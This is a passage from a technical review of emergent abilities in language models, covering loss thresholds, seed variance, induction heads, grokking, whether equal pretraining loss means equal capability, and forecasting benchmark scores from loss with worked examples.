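Their objection depends on a distinction between smooth and predictable measures. A measure is smooth if it changes little when models change little. It is predictable if someone who has tested only smaller models can say what a larger one will score. A smooth curve drawn through existing results shows that a measure is smooth, but not that it is predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when. "So in that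 sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. Wei's 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* likewise gives difficulty of prediction as the first reason why emergence matters.

A small error in forecasting the smooth measure can become a large error in forecasting the useful one. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get each token of a 20-token answer right with probability 0.95, but the true figure is 0.90. Because of that error of 5 percentage points, the developer expects the model to get 36 percent of answers fully right when it actually gets 12 percent.

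The smooth measure may also leave out something that accuracy depends on, such as the probabilities of the wrong answers. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues tracked the average log probability of the right answers and of the wrong ones. Both rose as models grew, because larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities. Accuracy rose sharply only at the size where the two averages separated. The average for the right answers improved steadily, but extending that trend alone would not have shown where the sharp rise would begin.

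The success rate can follow a smooth curve that still bends. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks that test in-context learning with deliberately odd patterns. On five, progress was faster than their formula allows, because each increase in size cut the total loss by a larger fraction than the one before. The curves for these five tasks have no break, but a straight line through the smaller models would underestimate the larger ones. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve was unclear.

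Under the assumptions of Hu and colleagues, the need to get several steps right cannot explain this acceleration. If each step follows their formula at its own rate, the steps that improve quickly soon stop causing failures, and overall progress slows because only the slow ones remain. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves quickly with size overtakes a slower one. Curves based on two mechanisms fitted better, but they also had more parameters to adjust, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial. If they are right, a forecast from small models could fail because a mechanism too weak to matter in those models takes over in larger ones.

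Both sides concede more in their papers than the dispute suggests. Wei and colleagues grant that small models were improving even when their scores didn't show it, and that their own analysis of loss doesn't explain the jumps or predict the model size at which they occur. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his colleagues are more careful. They deny claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and conclude only that some of those reported appear to be mirages. They recommend continuous scores for forecasting, or very large tests where only an all-or-nothing score will do. They add that the best score arguably depends on what people want from a model, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement also has thresholds.

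## Do any capabilities still appear abruptly under a continuous score?

One gain that still appears abruptly under a continuous score is on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared capability with pretraining loss instead of model size. Their models did no better than guessing on MMLU until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. This was true for continuous scores as well as for accuracy.

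By then, model size had become a poor measure of capability. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model used less training compute than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but beat it on MMLU, because Meta trained it on more tokens and filtered its text better. Loss depends on the amount of training as well as on size, so Du and colleagues expected it to predict a model's capabilities better.

### One curve for models of different sizes

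Du and colleagues trained all their models on one mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese, with one tokenizer and one architecture. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The loss is the average on the training text, but the models saw 93 percent of the documents only once.

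Du and colleagues used 12 tests, covering six kinds of task in both languages: factual quizzes, common-sense completion, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and mathematical word problems. On each test, models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. At a loss of about 2.0, for instance, model size made no visible difference to the TriviaQA score. When the scores were plotted against compute instead, models of different sizes fell on different curves on most tests.

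Within each family, published results for LLaMA and Pythia also fell on a shared curve of performance against loss. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which early in its training did worse than smaller models with the same loss, perhaps because Meta had smoothed the curves it published. Later studies have tested whether equal loss means equal capability when models differ in more ways than those within a family do.

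### Four tests that stayed at chance

Scores on eight of the 12 tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of those problems), all three long runs stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then improved gradually. So a fall in loss from 2.4 to 2.3 improved quiz answers and reading comprehension but not scores on the exams or word problems, while a fall from 2.2 to 2.1 improved scores on all 12 tests.

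It is surprising that four tests, in two languages and two formats, share a threshold. Du and colleagues think these four are harder than the rest. Their best comparison is with RACE, a reading test that uses the same multiple-choice format as MMLU but supplies an article containing the answers. Scores on RACE improved from the start, which counts against the idea that at a loss of 2.2 nats the models merely learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

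The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four hard tests, so the evidence for the threshold comes from three training runs. LLaMA and Pythia couldn't add to it, because even the largest Pythia model is at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not published the scores LLaMA got on them during training. But Du and colleagues found similar turning points on three of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

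### Why the Brier score didn't remove the threshold

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave the right option. The other was the Brier score in its full form, which adds up the squared errors on all four options, so that lower is better. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores

(1 - 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The next table compares four ways of answering a test where A, B, C and D are correct equally often, as on MMLU and C-Eval.

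| Probabilities the model gives | Average probability of the right option | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on A, whatever the question | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 on A and 0.1 on each other option, whatever the question | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 on every option | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 on the right option and 0.2 on each other option | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Only the model in the last row has any information about the right answers. The others' answers don't depend on the question, yet their Brier scores range from 1.50 to 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by spreading its probability more evenly across the letters. This seems to have happened at losses above 2.2 nats. The Brier score was already falling there, but it didn't get below 0.75 until the loss crossed that threshold. The probability of the right option, which a change in the preferred letter can't affect, also stayed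 at the level of guessing until then.

This is good evidence in the case of MMLU, because the test has about 14,000 questions and an edge of even one percentage point over guessing would probably have shown. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, on 1,319 problems that take several steps of written working, so a model that could solve one such problem in 3,000 would usually have scored zero. The two word-problem thresholds could therefore still be artefacts of scoring.

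Du and colleagues also argue that Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth Brier curves obscure a threshold. They suspect that Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of answer options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four BIG-Bench tasks, and only the largest model would have done better. That may be right, but a curve can cross the guessing level without a jump. Even on MMLU, scores start to improve when loss falls to 2.2 nats and then climb gradually. The continuous scores show improvement starting suddenly, but no leap to high performance.

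A test's average score can also stay flat while models' answers change. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions of six tests by difficulty and uses a continuous score similar to Brier's. As models grow, they first get worse at the hardest questions and then better. On the easiest questions, they improve, get worse and then improve steadily. These opposite trends can cancel out in the average, so a test may look flat before a threshold.

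### Emergence defined by loss

These results led Du and colleagues to redefine emergence. They call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If L is the loss and η the threshold, then

score above guessing = f(L) when L is below η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. To recover the older definition by size, they use a scaling law for models trained on a fixed amount of text, L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant. The ability then appears at a model size of

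N = N₀ × (η - E)^(-1/α)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an ability appears when loss falls to 2.2, E is 1.8, α is 0.3 and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.6. To reach 2.2, the part of the loss above E must halve from 0.8 to 0.4, which takes about 10 billion parameters. If training on more text lowers every model's loss by 0.1, the ability appears at about 5 billion parameters instead, though the threshold in loss is still 2.2. This could explain why Wei and colleagues found the same ability at different sizes in different families of models.

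*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) provides some independent support from a much simpler setting. It follows small models of several sizes as they learn an artificial recall task. Larger models acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but nearly all the models acquired it at the same loss. The model labelled "tiny" acquired one of the abilities at a slightly higher loss than the others did.

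The 2.2-nat threshold is specific to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the losses in OpenAI's chart. To make such thresholds comparable, Du and colleagues suggest testing models on a shared public text and correcting for vocabulary size. They haven't tested very different architectures or other training algorithms, and they note that fine-tuning on instructions can raise MMLU and GSM8K scores without further pretraining. They also warn that further thresholds at lower losses aren't guaranteed. Their results therefore give little support to a forecast like Pachocki's, which places new capabilities at a loss that no model has reached.

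### A smooth average over lucky and unlucky runs

Du and colleagues did one long training run at each model size, as almost everyone does, because large runs are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained up to 250 small models at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

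In one experiment, 200 transformers (the kind of network behind nearly all language models) of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that mostly failed and one of models that mostly succeeded, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

The table shows what this does to a chart. It assumes that a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed one 10 percent.

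| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Score of a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but in the middle rows no single run scores close to it. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a jump at some size, and which size is partly luck. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line from the same task, data and settings by choosing different seeds.

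To check whether exact match had created the clusters, they replaced it with a continuous counterpart. They took the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token, since one wrong token makes the whole sum wrong, and averaged this over the test. The two clusters remained under this score.

They then tried real language models on MMLU. Training many from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and randomized the parameters of its last attention layer and its output layer. They trained 80 such copies further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. When questions made up 10 percent, the copies split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25 percent, the level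 expected from guessing, or higher. With more than 20 percent questions, every copy scored about 25 percent or higher. Every copy of the larger 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with 10 percent questions.

At the 10 percent mixture, the split also appeared in the log loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the copies formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). The training losses of the same 80 copies formed a smooth distribution with one peak, so the average loss did not show that some copies had acquired the skill and others hadn't.

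A third experiment taught models to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order, and the models were tested on new sentences to see which rule they had learned. Scores for three-layer models clustered around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

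Zhao and colleagues conclude that both sides of the dispute are partly wrong. Jumps in single runs can be real, even under a continuous score, but the size at which one run jumps need not be the smallest size that can learn the skill. On the addition task, successes first appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The experiments used toy tasks and partly rebuilt models, and the MMLU split was mainly about learning a format. Luck may matter less in long pretraining runs on varied text. All three of Du and colleagues' long runs began to beat guessing at about the same loss, which fits that view, though three runs is a small sample.

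### Copying from earlier in the text

Researchers have also looked for abrupt changes inside networks during training. The clearest case in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that finds relevant earlier tokens and passes information forward from them. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If "Dursley" has already appeared in a text, a model with induction heads can complete the name once its first token reappears.

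Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The gap was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, grew to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. On average, the probability a model gave the correct 500th token rose from at most 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct 50th to about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed during the same stretch. Some predictions got worse, such as that of "Potter" after "Mrs" in a passage where every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

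The total loss briefly falls faster here, making a small bump that is the only departure from the curve's usual steady flattening. Olsson and colleagues point out that this is exceptional, and that the change when a model learns arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve". Copying has a visible effect because, unlike most skills, it is useful in nearly every document.

Experiments on small models showed that induction heads cause the improvement. Removing the heads from a trained model greatly reduced its in-context learning. Single-layer models normally never form induction heads, which require two layers, and these models showed no jump. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, the jump appeared. For large models, the only evidence is that the heads formed at the same time as the jump, as seen in about 15 snapshots per run, and other mechanisms may have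 formed in the same period.

Every tested model with more than one layer went through this change, so it probably happens in today's large models too. But because it comes in the first 1 or 2 percent of a large model's training and is about equally big at every size, it can't explain why one large model can do something that a slightly smaller one can't. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that a small language model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and only then formed the induction circuit.

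### Grammar in BERT

An abrupt change had a much larger effect on the loss in BERT, a 2018 Google model. BERT is a masked language model, which predicts words hidden within a text instead of the next word. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it three times with different seeds, and each time the loss fell sharply over a stretch of 20,000 to 30,000 training steps.

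The plunge had two parts. First, some attention heads began to link each word with its grammatical partners, such as an adjective with its noun. After that change was nearly complete, the model became able to tell grammatical sentences from slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Both changes were abrupt even under continuous scores.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the ability depends on the heads. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever a head attended to a word's grammatical partners. When the penalty applied throughout training, the specialised heads didn't form and the grammatical ability didn't appear. When it applied for only the first 3,000 steps, the model was slightly better at 100,000 steps than an ordinary one, although this advantage faded with longer training. The specialised heads seem to compete with some other useful strategy early in training.

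This is stronger causal evidence than there is for induction heads in large models. But it comes from a model with about 110 million parameters that was trained on a different task, and next-token models may learn grammar differently. The effect on the loss is also unusually large because grammar affects almost every sentence.

### A change that the loss didn't show

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a change in a model's writing while its training and validation losses stayed smooth. In five separate runs, they trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and had it write text at intervals. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), the average length of the real words it produced rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of non-words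 peaked and then collapsed, and "you" replaced fragments such as "y" and "yo".

Hong and Hong argue that scoring can't explain this, because they used continuous statistics. But those statistics are computed from counts of correct words, and a word is correct only if every character is right. Small gains per character would compound, as they do in five-digit sums. One of the statistics is the variance of the number of correct words in each stretch of 21, divided by its mean. If each word were independently correct with probability q, this ratio would be 1 - q, so it would fall as more words were correct. That could account for much of the change they describe, though not for the temporary rise in errors. They acknowledge that they tested one small model on one small dataset, so the result is very weak evidence about large models.

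Splitting the loss itself is a better way to find hidden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that abrupt changes happen throughout training and that averaging the loss hides them. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in the loss by direction of movement in the model's parameters, then groups the examples whose losses change together. Using it on artificial arithmetic and English text, they found groups that match recognisable skills. Wang and colleagues have published the loss curves of a million individual tokens from their own training runs, which should let others look for such changes in ordinary text.

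### Delayed generalisation

Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and only much later, suddenly, learn the rule behind them. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as they would on a clock with 113 hours, so 60 plus 70 is 17. They trained the network on 30 percent of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but failed on the others until about epoch 10,000, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

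They worked out how the finished network adds two numbers. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads off the number at the resulting angle. It does this at five different speeds of rotation at once. This let them check, at earlier stages of training, how well the network did using only those five speeds and how well it did without them.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Inside the network |
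|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | It memorises the training sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | The rotation method gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Memorised answers disappear |

The last stage happens because of weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters towards zero during training. Once the rotation method works, the memorised answers are unnecessary, so weight decay shrinks the parameters that store them. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to generalise.

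Test loss, a continuous score, dropped abruptly even though the method that made the drop possible had been developing steadily for 8,000 epochs. So neither an abrupt change in a continuous score nor a flat loss proves how fast the network itself is changing.

It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. The network saw the same 3,800 or so sums thousands of times, whereas Du and colleagues' models saw most of their text once. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough different sums, the delay between memorising and generalising vanished, but both losses still fell sharply after a number of epochs. Du and colleagues suggest that something similar could explain their threshold, since a model might master one pattern, such as addition, while still predicting the rest of its text poorly, but they didn't look inside their models to check.

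Measures like the ones Nanda and colleagues used might in principle give warning of a new capability before it shows in any score, but so far they work mostly in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had to understand the complete mechanism before they could see it forming, and even then they could not predict when the test loss would drop.

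## Do two models with the same loss have the same capabilities?

A curve of capability against loss is useful only if models with the same loss have roughly the same capabilities. The models on such a curve usually differ in size, design or length of training. If these differences changed a model's score without changing its loss, the points would scatter and no single curve would fit them. Lourie and colleagues call the necessary match the perplexity–capability correspondence. A model's score S must depend on its loss L and on nothing else:

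S = f(L)

Models that reached the irreducible loss would all give the true probabilities, so they would meet this condition on any prompt resembling the test text. Above that loss, models that make different predictions can have the same average loss, so only experiments can show how closely equal loss corresponds to equal capability.

### Changing the model and keeping the data

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes shared one curve, but their models also shared a design, a tokenizer and a mixture of text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied these factors separately. They trained models of about 420 million parameters, added public ones, and compared more than 6,000 saved copies on nine tests. Their score was the log loss on the right answer given the question, which keeps improving even where accuracy is stuck at the level of guessing.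 For models trained on the same data, it followed the formula

loss on answers = K × (loss on text - E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on that data can reach on text, and E₂ is the lowest they can reach on answers. K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training data moved this curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer moved it slightly when losses were measured in bits per byte. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running internal state, also moved it slightly. Changing the model's size, the length of text it read at once or the settings of the training algorithm barely moved it.

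Direct comparisons between Llama and Mamba mostly support this. After about 8 billion tokens from the Pile, a mixture of books, papers, code and web pages, both had an average loss of 3.41 on five kinds of text. Their average losses on the answers to five tests were 4.68 and 4.70. The losses matched less closely for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value. Both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out pages from that set, but Llama's loss on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, was 5.73 and Mamba's was 5.27. The match is therefore more reliable for averages over many tests than for any single test.

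Some public models also did not lie on the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause was weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, but they did not test this.

Lourie and colleagues checked this correspondence for a smaller design change, the position of the normalization layers that keep a transformer's internal values in a steady range. On several easy tests, both versions followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. If the data stays fixed, researchers can therefore compare designs by how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, and skip most of the benchmarks.

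In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) kept the documents fixed and changed how models used them. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on text from Dolma-3, an open collection. Some models read each document once, some read it up to 64 times, and others also read paraphrases written by another language model. When capability was plotted against validation loss, all the runs fell on one curve. This held for average accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense, and for bits per byte on the right answers to harder tests such as GSM8K, where the accuracy of models this small would be close to zero.

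The result for paraphrases is a little surprising, because rewriting documents as questions, tables and other formats changes the style of the training text. But every paraphrase came from the same collection, and the mixture of original documents never changed. Both scores are also averages, so they can hide opposite shifts on individual tests.

### Changing the data

Two of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Llama models allow a direct comparison of training data. Both have 417 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu and the other from C4, a broader collection of web pages.

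| Log loss on | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of text, average | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Answers to MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| Answers to ARC-Easy | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| Answers to HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| Answers to PIQA (handling physical objects) | 3.96 | 3.76 |

The two models have the same average loss on text to two decimal places, but their losses on MMLU answers differ by 3.09 nats. The right answer's tokens are therefore about 22 times as probable, on average, under the model trained on educational pages as under the C4 model. The C4 model is slightly better at everyday common sense.

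The MMLU gap probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Much larger models still guess on MMLU, so these two would probably score similarly. Some of the gap may come from familiarity with exam-style questions. Still, someone who knew only the average loss would have expected no gap. Lourie and colleagues accept that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and recommend their method only for research that keeps the data fixed.

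### More code at the same loss

For example, suppose a developer trains two models of the same size on the same number of tokens. Code makes up 10 percent of the first model's training text and 30 percent of the second's, and the rest is prose.

In the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the part of the loss caused by limited data shrinks as the number of tokens to the power -0.37. If this holds separately for code and for prose, tripling the code cuts that part of the loss on code by about a third, say from 0.60 to 0.40 nats. Reducing prose from 90 to 70 percent of the mixture raises the same part of the loss on prose by about a tenth, say from 0.50 to 0.55 nats. Nothing else changes. The total losses, with invented values for the remaining parts, are as follows.

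| Share of code in training | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Average, test text 20% code | Average, test text 50% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 1.85 |
| 30% | 2.35 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 1.78 |

On test text that is one-fifth code, the second model's 0.05-nat rise in loss per token on prose exactly cancels its 0.20-nat fall on code, because 0.8 × 0.05 equals 0.2 × 0.20. But the two models have different skills. Compared with the first model, the second assigns a typical 20-token line of code e^4, or about 55, times the probability, and a 20-token sentence of prose only 37 percent of the probability. Programming ability would therefore improve greatly with no fall in average loss.

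The last column shows that which model looks better can also depend on the test text. The second model's loss is 0.07 nats lower on text that is half code, but would be 0.05 nats higher on pure prose. Real mixtures are more complicated, since training on code may also help with prose, and training on prose may help with code.

### Thirty-one public models

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models from different companies fall nearly on one line when their average benchmark scores are plotted against their loss, despite their different training data. They compared 31 public base models, which also differed in size, design and tokenizer. They prompted the models on 12 benchmarks and measured their loss in bits per character, which, like bits per byte, allows for different tokenizers. The correlation between loss and average score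 was about -0.95 in each of three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

Huang and colleagues matched the test text to the skill, which probably explains much of this. They compared knowledge scores with loss on web pages, coding scores with loss on code from GitHub, and mathematics scores with loss on mathematical papers. In the worked example above, the model trained on more code would have a lower loss on GitHub and probably a higher coding score, so it would move along the line. They also used very recent text, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and gave every model the same 1,900-token window. The models' developers probably also used many of the same web pages, which would make their data less varied than one would expect from the list of companies.

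*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relation found in natural language should extend to code, which has strict syntax and formally defined abstractions. The caution is reasonable, but Huang and colleagues tested coding separately, mainly in Python, and found the same strong correlation.

A correlation of -0.95 also allows real differences between models with similar losses. A straight line accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 31 percent of their standard deviation. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would be about 5 points, enough for a model with slightly higher loss to score better than one with lower loss. Huang and colleagues left out poorly trained models, so their line isn't evidence about abilities that appear only below some threshold of loss.

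### Equal loss before fine-tuning

The models in these studies answered questions with their parameters unchanged. Developers often fine-tune a model before using it, and loss then corresponds less closely to capability. In *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 200 versions of T5, a Google model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. They trained every version, from 5 million to 30 billion parameters, on C4 for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on 17 language tasks.

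Pretraining loss depended mostly on the number of parameters and little on the network's shape. Scores after fine-tuning also depended on shape, and networks with more layers tended to score higher. The table gives some results on SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.7 billion | 24 | 1.605 | 76.0 |
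| Large, deeper | 1.1 billion | 36 | 1.564 | 79.3 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 24 | 1.487 | 78.0 |
| XL, deeper | 3.8 billion | 32 | 1.500 | 79.9 |
| XXL | 11.3 billion | 24 | 1.430 | 79.2 |

The deeper Large model has a higher loss than XL but scores 1.3 points more, with little more than a third of the parameters. A straight line between the ordinary Large and XL models would predict a score of 76.7 at the deeper model's loss. The extra depth therefore added about 2.7 points, more than the gain from the ordinary Large model to XL.

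Over a wide range, lower loss still goes with better scores. For example, the 61-million-parameter T5 had a loss of 2.02 and scored only 62.9. Tay and colleagues accept this trend but argue that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where the model with lower loss can score worse.

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning reuses a model's internal representations, while the loss measures only its final predictions. To separate the two, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained masked language models on artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. They trained the models almost to the irreducible loss, where the models' predictions are nearly the same. Then they tested the representations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the model's internal values without changing the model.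 On one type of artificial text, the probe had to identify a hidden grammatical category.

A normally trained model with 235 million parameters had a loss of 3.204, and a probe given its internal values was right 89.9 percent of the time. Another model of the same design, trained with an added objective meant to spoil its representations, had almost the same loss, 3.206, but its probe was right only 83.1 percent of the time. A probe given the true probabilities instead of a model's internal values was right only 71.2 percent of the time, although those probabilities give the lowest possible loss, 3.196. Larger models also beat smaller ones at nearly equal loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points on three types of artificial text.

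This is good evidence that loss does not determine how useful a model's representations are, but not that two models with equal loss would answer prompts differently. Near the irreducible loss, their predictions on this kind of text are almost identical, so their answers would be too.

### Lower loss and worse results

Further pretraining can even make a fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in one training run. The base model kept improving on every test as training went from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the copies on the same examples of helpful answers, searching for the best learning rate for each. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3 percent worse at following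 instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token copy, and about 2 percent worse on ARC's science questions.

The copies also came from points with different learning rates, because the rate falls during a pretraining run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

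Suppose extra pretraining lowers a model's loss from 2.50 to 2.47 nats, but the loss added by fine-tuning grows from 0.05 to 0.10 nats. The fine-tuned model's loss then rises from 2.55 to 2.57. Springer and colleagues did not see extra pretraining worsen fine-tuned performance in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models were trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the problem may arise only in small models with extremely long training.

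*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that read molecules as strings of symbols. Sagawa and Kojima trained masked models of up to 204 million parameters and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV. They varied model size, amount of data and length of training one at a time, and the loss fell in every case.

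Larger models did better on most tasks. More data usually helped up to 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion the gains shrank or reversed. Longer training helped least. For a model with 4.9 million parameters, fine-tuned results levelled off early, and on 26 of the 36 tasks linear probe results tended to get worse as the loss fell. Average results peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data.

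A mismatch between training and test molecules can't easily explain this, because the loss on the test molecules kept falling too. Sagawa and Kojima also tried a measure that had worked for Liu and colleagues, the flatness of the loss, which is how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Flatness improved steadily but the task results did not, so flatness predicted them no better than the loss did.

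The study is weak evidence about ordinary language models. By the end of its first pass, the small model had trained on about 8,700 tokens per parameter, even more than OLMo-1B. The training strings also never include labels for whether a molecule acts against HIV, so a model can get better at predicting symbols without learning anything about HIV activity. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains many questions with their answers.

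### When equal loss is a fair comparison

If two base models learned from the same mixture of data, equal loss on the same text is good evidence that they will show similar capabilities when tested by prompting. Even then, loss predicts a model's average score across tests better than its score on any single test. Measuring loss on text that matches the skill, as Huang and colleagues did, can make up for some differences in training data.

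OpenAI's chart meets only some of these conditions. It pairs the losses of base models with the capabilities of finished products, and the mix of training data has probably changed since 2022. The chart is therefore more useful for comparing neighbouring models trained on similar data than for comparing models across the full range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

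## How well can benchmark scores be forecast from loss?

Before spending months of computing time on one large model, a developer would like to know what it will be able to do. Scaling laws forecast loss fairly well, so developers usually forecast a benchmark score by forecasting the loss first. The developer trains a series of small models and fits two formulas to the results, one that gives loss from compute (or from model size and data) and one that gives the score from loss. The developer then uses the first formula to predict the large model's loss and the second to convert that loss into a predicted score.

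The formula for the score is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L - L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is how far the curve rises above b, usually enough to bring the score to 100 percent or close to it. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up that rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. The curve is flat at the start because weak models guess, and at the end because no score can exceed 100 percent.

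### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose a developer's models follow the law

loss = 1.8 + 0.8 × C^-0.15

where C is compute, measured in multiples of what the smallest model used. The benchmark has four options per question, so b is 25 percent and a is 75. Let L₀ be 2.2 nats and k be 20.

| Loss (nats per token) | Compute needed, roughly | Score | Gain from the last 0.1 nats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
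| 2.5 | 2.4 | 25.2% | |
| 2.4 | 6.8 | 26.3% | 1 |
| 2.3 | 23 | 33.9% | 8 |
| 2.2 | 100 | 62.5% | 29 |
| 2.1 | 690 | 91.1% | 29 |
| 2.0 | 10,000 | 98.7% | 8 |
| 1.9 | 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 1 |

The two middle falls in loss bring 57 of the 75 points. The last fall takes a hundred times as much compute as everything before it and brings one point.

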